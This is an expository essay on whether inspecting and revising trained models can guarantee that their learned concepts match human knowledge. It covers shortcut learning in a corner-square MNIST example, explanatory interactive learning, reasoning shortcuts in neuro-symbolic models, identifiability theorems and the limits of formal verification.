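# Can inspecting and correcting a trained model guarantee that its knowledge matches human knowledge?

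## The claim, the procedure behind it and its six premises

A modern image classifier or language model turns inputs into answers using a rule that no person wrote. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs match the answers supplied with a set of examples, and the resulting rule is hard to read from those numbers. Researchers have therefore built tools for inspecting and revising models. *Inspection* means examining a model's explanations, its internal concepts or its responses to altered inputs to learn what the model relies on. *Revision* means changing the model in response to what inspection showed, by training it further, editing part of it or supplying new data.

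People inspect and correct trained models in the hope that the models will give right answers for reasons a person would accept. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) wrote that people need mechanisms for inspecting and revising models "to guarantee that the model's learned knowledge is aligned with human knowledge". This makes inspection and revision necessary for a guarantee but leaves open whether they are sufficient. That question is harder, and it is the one that matters to anyone who has to decide whether an inspected and corrected model is fit for use.

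### A digit classifier that uses the corner of the picture

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a small example that the field still uses. They added a 4×4-pixel gray square to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square identifies the digit. The gray level for digit *y* is 255 − 25*y*, so every 3 has a square of shade 180 and every 7 has one of shade 80. In the test images, the shades are random.

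Two rules now fit the training images, one based on the pen strokes and the other on the square. A network that uses the square has learned nothing about digits, so it will classify a 7 with a square of shade 180 as a 3.

The usual check on a classifier is to hold back a random part of the data and count the right answers on it. That check can't detect reliance on the square, because held-back training images contain the same squares with the same code, and a network that uses the square scores just as well as one that uses the strokes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons in which shape, position and the number of white pixels all predict the label. As long as the test images come from the same source as the training images, the score can't be used to work out which of the three rules a network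 follows. Ross and colleagues could expose the square because they had put it there and knew to randomise it, but with a real dataset somebody has to suspect such a feature before they can test for it.

A *shortcut* is a cue of this kind, one that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a reason a person would accept. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define the term formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Some subset of the input features is relevant to the intended task. A correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the spurious feature must carry information in training that the proper feature lacks, and must carry none once the model is in use. The corner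 square fits that definition only for digits written so badly that the strokes leave some doubt, which is a reason to prefer the broader one.

### What a person can look at

An *attribution map* scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to the prediction. The simplest kind is the input gradient, which measures how much a very slight change to each pixel would change the output. LIME, another common method, alters chunks of the image, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results. If the digit network uses the square, an accurate map gives high scores to the corner.

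The person answers with a *rationale*, which marks the parts of the input that should or should not matter. In text classification, this is usually a snippet of the text. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives the example of "great movie" as the rationale for calling a review positive. For the digits, it is a mask over the pixels of the square.

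A map's *plausibility* is how well it agrees with the rationale, and its *faithfulness* is how well it reflects what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two must be kept separate, since either can occur without the other. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted part and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

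*Reliance* is how far a model's output depends on a given cue, measured by changing or isolating that cue. For the digits, that means repainting the square and checking the network's output. When an experimenter has set a model's true reliance in advance, trying an inspection method on that model is a *known-answer test*, because the method's finding can be compared with the correct one.

Even an accurate map shows only which part of the input mattered to a prediction, and the prediction may depend on a particular property of that part. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a map that highlights a red sports car. The map does not show whether the prediction depended on the object being a car, being a sports car or being red. One response is to work with *concepts*, properties such as "striped" or "pedestrian" that a person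 can name and a model may represent. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts from the input and then predicts its answer from that list alone, so a person can read the list and overrule an entry.

### The loop

*Explanatory interactive learning* (XIL) repeatedly inspects and revises a model. Friedrich and colleagues write it as an algorithm that starts with a model, a set of fully annotated examples and a pool of examples that lack a label or a checked explanation. Each round has four steps.

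1. Select. The program draws examples from the pool, at random or by a rule such as preferring those on which the model is least certain.
2. Explain. The program computes the model's prediction for each example and an explanation of it, typically an attribution map.
3. Obtain. A person looks at the input, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects whichever of the last two is wrong.
4. Revise. The corrected examples join the annotated set and the model trains on them.

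In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) call the part of the loop that involves a person a debugging session and the rest the update step. The loop is meant for cases where the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A person can't correct that reason if they see only that the network identified a 7 correctly.

The rounds stop when the budget runs out or the model is "good enough", which the algorithm doesn't define. No step measures whether the model agrees with the person in general, so any assurance of agreement has to come from what the person could see in the Explain step and what training did in the Revise step.

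Most methods carry out the revision by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises. The general form, which Friedrich and colleagues take over from earlier work, is

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\,\text{expl}_X\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $f_\theta(X)$ for its predictions on the inputs *X*. The prediction loss grows when predictions differ from the labels *y*. The explanation loss grows when the model's explanation departs from the person's correction, $\text{expl}_X$, and the weight λ sets how much that counts. Ross and colleagues fill in the explanation loss with input gradients:

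$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel *d* of image *n* should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to digit *k* for that image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the mask is 1 for the 16 pixels of the square and 0 for the other 768. Training then reduces the gradient on those 16 pixels.

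The penalty in this formula does not cover the 768 pixels, so it discourages one wrong reason without identifying a right one. Friedrich and colleagues themselves warn that even if a model is not wrong in the marked region, that does not show it is right. Some methods reward attention to the right region instead, but they do not stop the network from using the square as well. The penalty is also soft, so a network can keep some of its reliance on the square if the gain in prediction outweighs the penalty. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over a hard ban because human masks may be imprecise.

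A different method changes the training data and leaves the objective alone. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) uses one version of it alongside the penalty. The program copies an image, scrambles the region that should not matter and keeps the label. For the digits, that would mean several copies of the same 7 with squares of different shades. The person uses the explanation to decide what to scramble, but it plays no part in the training itself.

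### Guidance and revision

The formula can be applied from the first step of training or to a finished model, and these are different interventions. Under *guidance*, the penalty is present from the start, so the network may never come to depend on the square. Under *revision*, the network already depends on the square and must be trained out of it. Correcting a trained model is revision, but most of the experiments test guidance. Friedrich and colleagues remark that earlier work often simulated the interaction with a model trained from scratch, and their own standard experiments also apply the explanation penalty from the beginning. They add a separate test, "Switch XIL on", in which the network trains on the misleading images for 50 epochs (full passes through the data) before the penalty is applied.

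Often, no person inspects the model either. Satriani and colleagues simulate user feedback with the outlines of people that already come with their image collection. This is a sensible way to save effort when comparing methods, but it assumes that somebody has already found the flaw and outlined it correctly, which is a good part of what inspection is supposed to achieve.

### Three strengths of claim

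"Guarantee" can mean several things, and the evidence for each looks different.

A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contrasts this with testing, which checks particular scenarios, and adds the standard caution that a proof about a mathematical model of a system is only as good as that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists what such a guarantee needs: a model of the world, a specification of what the system must satisfy, and a verifier that connects the two. For the digits, one could write the specification "no change in the shade of a corner square ever changes the answer". This is exact, and a verifier might be able to prove or disprove it for a small network. "The network knows what people know about sevens" is not exact, because nobody has written that knowledge down. Geirhos and colleagues observe that for complex problems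 the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, and that this is why people turn to machine learning.

A statistical bound limits how often a system fails, but without certainty. Suppose a tester repaints the square in *n* images and the answer never changes. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the counts: 29 trials without a failure bound the rate below 0.10, 299 below 0.01 and 2,995 below 0.001. The trials must be independent and must come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Three thousand trials with repainted squares therefore bound only the rate of failures caused by repainting the square, in images like the ones tested,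 and not failures caused by other cues.

Experimental support, which is weaker still, consists of findings that a method reduced reliance on a known cue in certain models and on certain datasets. Such findings can be very good reasons to use the method, but they do not quantify how well it will work on the next model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not count ordinary evaluations as a guarantee.

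### The six premises

The argument that inspection and revision bring a model's knowledge into line with human knowledge needs all of the following.

1. *Standard*: the human knowledge that serves as the reference is correct, and people agree on it.
2. *Meaning*: the model's concepts mean what their names suggest.
3. *Faithfulness*: explanations report what the model uses.
4. *Completeness*: inspection would show flaws that nobody named in advance.
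5. *Correction*: revision changes the model's reliance as well as its explanations.
6. *Coverage*: the result holds on inputs that nobody inspected, and after later changes to the model.

The argument needs all six premises, so moderate confidence in each does not justify much confidence in the argument. If each premise has a 95 percent chance of holding and nobody knows how the failures overlap, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 70 to 95 percent. *R-BED* recommends the same kind of bound for unknown overlap. The digit network shows that each premise can fail while the other five hold.

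A reviewer who has never seen a crossed seven might take the bar through the stem for stray ink and mark it as irrelevant. The map was accurate and the training worked as intended, but the network has adopted the reviewer's mistake and now ignores a stroke that helps to tell a 7 from a 1. Whether a cue is a flaw can also be disputed. If the squares were a sorting code that a clerk had added after reading each digit, using them would be sensible. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point about pictures of birds, where the background is a spurious cue if the task is to recognise the bird and a relevant one if the task is to recognise the habitat. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine one may want a model to do better than people, in which case matching the human rule is the wrong target.

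The premise about meaning could fail in a concept bottleneck model with a unit labelled "closed loop". The digits 0, 6, 8 and 9 have closed loops, and their squares have shades 255, 105, 55 and 30. If the unit switches on for those four shades, it gets every training image right without detecting loops. The explanation "6, because closed loop" correctly identifies the unit the final step used, and the reviewer has no reason to object. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meaning to the model's concepts that still yields correct answers.

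Unfaithful explanations are easy to produce, even by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns to generate explanations from examples that people wrote. If such a component were trained on people's markings of digits, it would highlight the strokes every time, whatever the network was using. Gradients can also mislead. Ross and colleagues note that they can be uninformatively small when an input lies far from the model's decision boundary. If the square has made a network extremely confident, a tiny change of shade may not affect the output at all, so the map stays dark in that corner even though the square determined the answer.

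Suppose the map is faithful and the reviewer competent, but whoever wrote most of the sevens used a thick pen. The network learns to rely on thickness, and its map correctly highlights the strokes, since that is where the thickness is. A reviewer looking for corner squares approves the image. Steinmann and colleagues observe that many methods for removing shortcuts depend on knowing beforehand what the shortcut is, so a flaw missed during inspection also goes uncorrected. The choice of which images to show matters too. Teso and colleagues warn that explanations can each be faithful yet together give an incomplete and overly favourable picture of the model.

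The premise about correction can fail. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe the model's behaviour, then forcing the explanations to match human knowledge should correct the behaviour too. But any change that makes the penalty small will satisfy the training objective, even if the network still relies on the square. The square takes only ten shades in the training images, 25 gray levels apart. Suppose the network's output is a step function of the shade, flat around each of the ten values and jumping halfway between them. The gradient on the square is then exactly zero at every training image, so the explanation loss is zero and the map no longer highlights the square, yet the network still gets the digit from it. Repainting the square would reveal this immediately, but looking at the map again would not. The map was accurate when the reviewer first saw it, and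 the revision made it misleading. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces a network like this.

Coverage fails if the revised network ignores squares in the corners but uses them again when a scanner places them halfway along an edge. Nobody can check every possible image by hand, since 784 pixels with 256 gray levels allow about 10^1888 of them. Jacovi and Goldberg raise the same difficulty for faithfulness, since proving it might require checking the entire input space, although one bad case can disprove it. The old reliance may also return if an owner later trains the corrected network on new images that contain informative squares. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) warns that such fine-tuning can rapidly overwrite the benefit of earlier, cleaner training.

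## Proofs about whether training fixes what a model's concepts mean

In the corner-square example, a unit labelled "closed loop" could get every training image right by detecting four shades of gray. Theorists have worked out when plentiful data and correct labels prevent this, mostly for *neuro-symbolic* models, which pair a neural network with explicit logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) brings the results together.

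These models have two parts. The *concept extractor* is a network that takes the input and outputs values for named concepts, such as "pedestrian: yes, red light: no". The *inference layer* turns those values into an answer, using a rule that people supply or the model learns. The training data usually contain inputs and answers but no concept values, since labelling concepts by hand is expensive. A reasoning shortcut is an error in the extractor that still lets the model give the right answers on the training data.

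The standard example is a car that decides from dashcam images whether to stop. Its rule, to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and otherwise go, is correct and complete. One extractor labels pedestrians and red lights correctly, while another swaps the two labels. The car stops in the same scenes with either extractor, so training on stop-or-go answers doesn't favour the correct one. More data would not help, even if it included every combination of pedestrians and lights.

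A model can confuse the two concepts in more ways than swapping them. The concepts have four combinations, three of which mean "stop". An extractor that processes the whole scene can assign any of the three stopping combinations to each of the three stopping situations, so 3³ = 27 mappings fit the data, and only one is correct. In general, each answer that follows from *M* combinations multiplies the number of fitting mappings by $M^M$.

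Marconato and colleagues say that a shortcut does no harm if people want only accurate answers that obey the rule. It causes problems when somebody reads the concepts or reuses them. When the swapped model stops for a pedestrian and no traffic light is in view, its stated reason is a red light. If engineers reuse its extractor in an ambulance whose rule allows crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will mistake pedestrians for red lights and, in an emergency, drive at them.

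### Counting the readings of a digit that fit the data

Pairs of handwritten digits illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose one extractor reads each image separately and treats all images of a given digit alike, and fixed arithmetic turns the two readings into an answer. The extractor then amounts to a map α from the ten digits to the ten digits, and there are 10¹⁰ such maps. The number that fit the training data depends on what the labels contain and which pairs occur.

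Suppose the label gives only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, and every pair of digits occurs. If the extractor read both 3 and 4 as odd numbers, their sum would come out even, which is wrong. To fit every label, the extractor must either preserve the parity of every digit or flip the parity of every digit. Either way, it can map each digit to any of five values. This gives 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps that fit the labels perfectly, only one of which reads every digit correctly.

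If the label gives the full sum of every pair, only the right map fits, because the pairs of equal digits determine each digit's value. For example, two 7s must add up to 14, so α(7) + α(7) = 14 and α(7) = 7.

Even with the full sum as the label, training does not fix what the digits mean if every pair has one even and one odd digit. If the extractor reads one even digit *k* too high, it must read every odd digit *k* too low to keep the sums right, and hence every even digit *k* too high. A negative *k* would push 0 below the lowest digit, and a *k* above 1 would push 8 past 9. So *k* is either 0, which gives the correct map, or 1, which swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. The swapping map gets every training answer right while misreading every digit. Given a 2 and a 4, a kind of pair absent from training, it reads 3 and 5 and answers 8 instead of 6.

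The rule was correct in all three cases and the labels had no errors. The cases differed in how much the labels revealed and which combinations occurred. A single labelled pair of 0s would rule out the swapping map, which would answer 2 instead of 0. A second label giving the product would also rule it out, because the map reads 0 × 3 as 1 × 2. Marconato and colleagues recommend this kind of multi-task training, using sums and products as their example, but add that for most applications nobody knows how to construct a natural extra task that removes every shortcut.

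The design of the extractor matters just as much. If it processed both images together and could output any pair of digits, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps would fit the full sums of all pairs. For parity, the number would be 50¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹. The encouraging result for sums therefore depends on processing the digits separately. Engineers can arrange that for two images side by side, but a street scene first has to be divided into objects, and the tool that does this makes errors of its own.

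A reviewer who corrects the extractor's reading of an image of a 3 supplies a concept label, which the training data lacked. In the parity task, one such correction eliminates all the maps that flip parity and leaves 5⁹ = 1,953,125 maps. Correcting each further digit divides the number of remaining maps by five, so five maps remain after nine digits and one after ten. Ten corrections suffice only because the extractor reads digits one at a time and treats all 3s alike. Marconato and colleagues note that if an extractor takes in whole scenes, in the worst case somebody must label every combination of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations.

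Developers can estimate the danger before training a model. The tool countrss estimates how many maps fit by writing the problem as a logical formula and approximating its number of solutions. A procedure by Takemura and colleagues checks whether exactly one map fits. Both require knowing the concepts, the rule and the combinations in the data, which is reasonable for digits but difficult for dashcam footage.

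### When the model also learns the rule

A concept bottleneck model usually learns its inference layer from data, which gives it more ways to reach the right answer for the wrong reason. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case.

They first had to decide what counts as a correct solution. If nobody labels the concepts in training, the extractor's outputs have no names, and it would be unreasonable to object that unit 2 holds what a person would have put in unit 1. Let *g* be the true concept values, α the map from true to learned values, β the learned inference layer and β\* the correct one. A model has the *intended semantics* if

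$$\alpha(g)=\psi(P_\pi\, g)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta(c)=\beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\,\psi^{-1}(c)\big)$$

Here $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts, and ψ reversibly relabels the values of each concept separately. The extractor may make these changes as long as the inference layer undoes exactly the same changes before it applies the correct rule. For example, an extractor that reads every digit *d* as 9 − *d* is acceptable if the inference layer subtracts the sum of the two readings from 18.

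A *joint reasoning shortcut* is any pair of extractor and inference layer that fits the training distribution as well as possible, but in which the extractor, the inference layer or both lack the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues give an example in which the task is to predict the parity of the sum of two digits, and the training data include odd-odd, even-even and odd-even pairs but no even-odd ones. The extractor outputs 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and the inference layer subtracts the second output from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the training pairs, which is correct, but −1 instead of 1 for an even-odd pair.

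Their counting theorem covers *deterministic* shortcuts, in which α and β send each combination of values to a single result and not to a spread of probabilities. The number of them is

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta^*(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ that occurs in training}\Big\}\;-\;C$$

The sum counts all the pairs that fit, and *C* is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. When the rule is fixed, *C* is 1 and the formula gives 19,531,249 shortcuts for parity. The number is far larger when the rule is learned. If the inference layer is written as a table with an answer for each of the 100 pairs of readings, an extractor that outputs only 0 or 1 uses just four entries. The other 96 can contain anything, so about 8 × 10²⁸ tables fit with that one extractor.

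For full sums over all pairs, the same formula gives zero. The extractor can't merge two digits, because they lead to different sums. It must therefore be one of the 10! = 3,628,800 ways of renaming the digits. Each renaming determines all 100 entries of the table, and the result always has the intended semantics.

That case matters because of the identification theorem that Bortolotti and colleagues prove. If the number of deterministic joint shortcuts is zero, every model that fits perfectly has the intended semantics. The theorem holds under these assumptions:

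1. The answer depends on the input only through the concepts.
2. The input determines the true concept values without ambiguity. A smudged digit or a pedestrian hidden behind a van violates this.
3. Each combination of concept values has exactly one correct answer.
4. The learned concepts have the same number and range of values as the true ones.
5. The extractor and the inference layer can represent any function, and training reaches the best possible fit to the true distribution, as if the data were unlimited.
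6. The inference layer satisfies *extremality*: hedging between two combinations that lead to different answers never makes it as confident as the better of the two would alone.

Extremality is the least familiar of these assumptions. Without it, a model could divide its belief among several concept readings without penalty, and a count of deterministic solutions would miss this. The 2025 paper required only that dividing belief this way not make the inference layer more confident. Marconato and colleagues require that it make the layer strictly less confident, and the argument needs this stricter condition. An inference layer that picks the most likely combination of concepts and answers with certainty meets the weaker condition, but it would let an extractor put 40 percent of its belief on a wrong concept without penalty.

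Real training never meets the fifth assumption exactly, but the requirement that the count be zero seems a much bigger problem. The count is zero only if the labels are rich enough to distinguish every concept from every other, which is rare for a classifier with two answers and a few dozen concepts.

### What happened in experiments

To test whether training finds the bad solutions proved to exist, Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on three tasks with known concepts: adding two digits, determining whether that sum is odd or even, and classifying computer-drawn scenes from Clevr, a dataset of simple objects. All the extractors processed digits or objects one at a time. The researchers reordered the learned concepts to match the true ones as closely as possible, then scored answers and concepts with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. They also measured *collapse*, the share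 of available concept values that the extractor never used.

DeepProbLog, which applies rules with probabilities, received the correct rule in advance, while a variant had to learn it. The bottleneck model received no concept labels. Deep Symbolic Learning learns concepts and a table of rules together. SENN, a self-explaining network, must also reconstruct the image from its concepts. BEARS averages several extractors.

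| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| DeepProbLog, rule learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
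| bears | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

On sums, where the theory predicts no shortcuts, most models learned the digits nearly perfectly without any digit labels. On parity, the models still answered well, but their concepts no longer matched the digits. A collapse of 0.80 means that the extractor used only two of its ten available values, as one would expect from a network that had learned only "odd" and "even". The learned rules scored between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or worse. On Clevr, the tested models scored 0.99 on answers but at most 0.25 on concepts, and those that had to learn the rule scored 0.01 on it.

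These are small tasks with artificial labels, and the experimenters chose parity because it has many shortcuts, but the results still show that networks find the shortcuts easily. Telling odd digits from even ones is simpler than telling all ten apart, and Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the result to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to settle on the simplest function that works.

They also tested how much supervision helps, using a bottleneck model and the biased parity data with no even-odd pairs. Without added supervision, the model scored 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on even-odd pairs. Training the inference layer on correct combinations of concepts and answers left the even-odd score at 0.01, while labeling every concept in the training set raised it to 0.40. Doing both raised it to 0.97, although the learned rule, tested separately on the unfamiliar pairs, still scored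 only 0.69 and varied widely between runs. Correcting the model's concepts was therefore not enough. Even with complete concept labels, the model failed on most of the even-odd pairs because nothing had determined its rule.

Three less demanding remedies did worse on the full parity task: a reconstruction penalty, a penalty for using too few concept values, and *contrastive learning*, which rewards the model for giving altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. None of them, alone or combined, improved the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning did reduce collapse, so the extractor kept the digits apart, but it didn't learn which digit was which.

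Results are better when the rule is fixed. In the table that Marconato and colleagues compile from the literature, concept labels removed all shortcuts on the digit, Kandinsky (abstract shapes) and Clevr tasks. So did anchoring each concept to a few labelled examples, which takes much less labelling. But researchers have tried only four of the ten listed strategies on the dashcam data, including these two, and none removed every shortcut.

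One can also look for shortcuts without concept labels by training several models to high accuracy and comparing their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts, models that fit the data perfectly and use the same fixed rule must agree, so disagreement between such models means the task has shortcuts. In the driving example, the models would agree about green lights and differ about pedestrians and red lights. Bears uses this idea. It pushes the models in its ensemble towards different solutions and treats their disagreement as uncertainty, which Marconato and colleagues suggest using to choose which concepts a person should label. Agreement proves less, because simplicity bias could easily lead five networks to the same wrong concept.

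### How far accurate answers limit errors in the concepts

The counting results concern perfect models. In practice, models make errors, and people want to know how wrong a model's concepts can be given the measured error rate on its answers.

Marconato and colleagues restate a discouraging theorem by Yang and colleagues, which uses *knowledge complexity*, the average number of concept combinations that the correct answer rules out. With |C| combinations in total, an answer can rule out at most |C| − 1, leaving just the true one. If the average is below |C| − 1 and the extractor can represent any function, then some extractor has zero risk on the answers and unlimited risk on the concepts.

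For digit sums, there are 100 possible pairs of digits. A sum of 0 rules out 99 of them, but a sum of 9 rules out only 90. If all pairs are equally common, the average is 93.3, below the required 99, so the theorem applies. The risk can be unlimited because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The theorem therefore shows that a model can answer with perfect accuracy while assigning a probability of 1 to wrong concepts, but it does not give the chance that training will produce such a model.

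A theorem by Wang and colleagues, in the same overview, yields a real bound by restricting the extractor. One extractor must read each of the *k* parts of the input separately, and the rule must be *k-unambiguous*, meaning that *k* copies of one value never give the same answer as *k* copies of another. Addition qualifies, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ. Parity does not. Under these conditions,

$$R_{\text{concept}}\;\le\;O\big(R_{\text{answer}}^{\,1/k}\big)$$

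as the answer risk approaches zero, where both risks are now simple error rates. The root appears because an error in one part may leave the answer unchanged. Unambiguity guarantees a wrong answer only when the extractor misreads all *k* copies of a value in the same way, which is much rarer than a single misreading. With two digits, cutting the error rate on answers by a factor of 100 cuts the bound on concept errors by a factor of 10.

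The companion result gives a number of training examples that suffices to keep the concept error below ε. For k digits, this number grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^k$, so halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many examples for two digits and about a thousand times as many for ten. The proof also assumes that some extractor in the class makes no errors on the answers and that the class is not too rich, in a technical sense. The data must also include examples with repeated values. If they contain only even-odd pairs, the swapping map makes no errors on the answers but gets every digit wrong, even though addition is still unambiguous.

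This is a proper guarantee that covers finite data and needs no concept labels, and the experiments on digit sums match its predictions. The two theorems are compatible because the bad extractor in the impossibility result processes both digits together, which the learnability result does not allow. Marconato and colleagues list proving a similar bound for richer extractors as an open problem.

### Naming concepts after training

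An alternative is to let the model learn any concepts and work out afterwards what they mean. One can run labelled images through the extractor, see which digit each output goes with, and name the outputs accordingly. This works perfectly if the network outputs 8 for every 4 and 4 for every 8.

Matching a model's concepts to human ones after training can't work once the extractor has merged two concepts. If it outputs 6 for every 0 and every 6, renaming that output can't separate them. Marconato and colleagues conclude that matching succeeds only if the extractor has already found the true concepts up to reordering and reversible relabelling, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The parity task supports this conclusion, since only 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 of the 19,531,250 maps that fit, about one in 680, keep all ten digits apart. The concept scores in the experiments also support it, because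 Bortolotti and colleagues computed them after applying the best available matching.

Even when a model keeps concepts separate, a person has to be able to recognise them. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe this as a name transfer game. The person turns knobs that each change one property of the input they understand, such as colour or size, and watches the model's internal values. If turning the "size" knob makes it clear which value tracks size, the person can give that value the name "size".

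They derive two conditions for success, which they together call *alignment*. First, each internal value should depend on only one property and stay the same when the others change. They prove that this is equivalent to *disentanglement*, which many researchers have treated as a mark of interpretability. But a disentangled value can depend on size alone and still rise and fall erratically as size increases, so a person couldn't say what it means. Alignment therefore also requires the value to move in one direction, on average, as the property increases.

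The two definitions give different results for the digit swap. A model that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 has the intended semantics if the inference layer undoes the swap. But it violates alignment, because a person who turns a knob from 0 to 9 would see 1, 0, 3, 2 and so on. A lookup table would solve this problem for digits, but an arbitrary scrambling of a continuous property, such as the size of a tumour, could keep all the information and still be useless to a doctor.

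Concept labels don't fully settle what a model's concepts mean either. Marconato, Passerini and Teso discuss *concept leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information about something other than what its name describes. In their example, an extractor learns the shape and size of a white figure on a black background, with complete labels for both. A second model that sees only those two concepts can then predict better than chance whether the figure is near the top right or the bottom left corner. The concepts could score well against their labels while carrying this extra information, and nobody would notice without testing for it. Marconato, Passerini and Teso show that alignment rules out leakage, but one still has to achieve alignment.

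Their framework also makes the vocabulary depend on the person. "Intraepithelial" is an essential concept for a pathologist but means nothing to most patients. A concept that matches a dataset's labels may also not match what a particular expert means by the same word. Even a perfect identification theorem links the model only to the concepts in the theorem's mathematical description of the data, so someone still has to establish that these are the concepts the reviewer has in mind.

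### Learning concepts by comparing classes

The theorems so far use labels that follow from the concepts by a rule. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) instead obtain a positive result from the differences between classes of things.

In this setting, hidden concepts produce each image through an unknown smooth process that loses no information. Some concepts depend on the object's class, and others, such as lighting, do not. For example, a shark goes with "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and a turtle with "ocean" and "shell". Unlike most earlier results, the theorem does not otherwise restrict the kinds of concept or the form of the process.

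Its main requirement is *structural diversity*. For each class-dependent concept, some group of classes must include exactly one class with that concept, while every other concept appears in at least one of the group's remaining classes. Sharks and turtles alone don't meet this requirement, because "predator" and "sleek body" always occur together. Adding a sleek animal that isn't a predator would make it possible to tell "predator" apart from the rest. The proof also requires that the concepts are independent of each other within a class, that the learned model reproduces the distribution of images for each class, that it has no more links between classes and concepts than really exist, and that the data vary enough. Under these conditions, the learned model recovers each class-dependent concept up to reordering and a reversible change of scale.

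Zheng and colleagues also prove that when diversity holds for only some concepts, whatever is unique to one class can still be separated from the concepts of the other. With just the shark and the turtle, for example, the model can isolate "predator and sleek body" as a bundle. This is a practical advantage, because most identifiability theorems guarantee nothing once an assumption fails. Over ten trials, the recovered concepts correlated better with the true ones on synthetic data that met the conditions than on data that did not. On photographs of clothing, the method found factors that look like sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width.

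Some classes don't differ in the ways that Zheng and colleagues' theorem requires, such as dog breeds that all bark and have fur. The theorem also concerns a model trained to reproduce images under a sparsity constraint, not an ordinary classifier inspected after training. It also leaves the factors unnamed. The researchers named one "sleeve length" after looking at pictures in which only that factor varied, as in the name transfer game.

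### Proving that a car stops for pedestrians

Formal verification has the same problem. It needs an exact specification, but nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so neuro-symbolic verification uses a trained concept extractor as the definition. The specification "the car always stops for pedestrians" becomes "whenever the extractor outputs *pedestrian*, the car stops".

The statement that the car stops whenever the extractor outputs *pedestrian* is true for the model with the swapped concepts. It would be true for any extractor, because it follows from the rule "stop if pedestrian or red light" whatever the image shows. An ambulance's rule is different, since it may pass a red light in an emergency but must always stop for pedestrians. The verifier will again confirm that the vehicle stops whenever the extractor outputs *pedestrian*. But if a person is in front of the ambulance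 during an emergency, the extractor outputs *red light* and the ambulance drives on. The proof is still correct, because it is about the output *pedestrian*, which this model produces for red lights.

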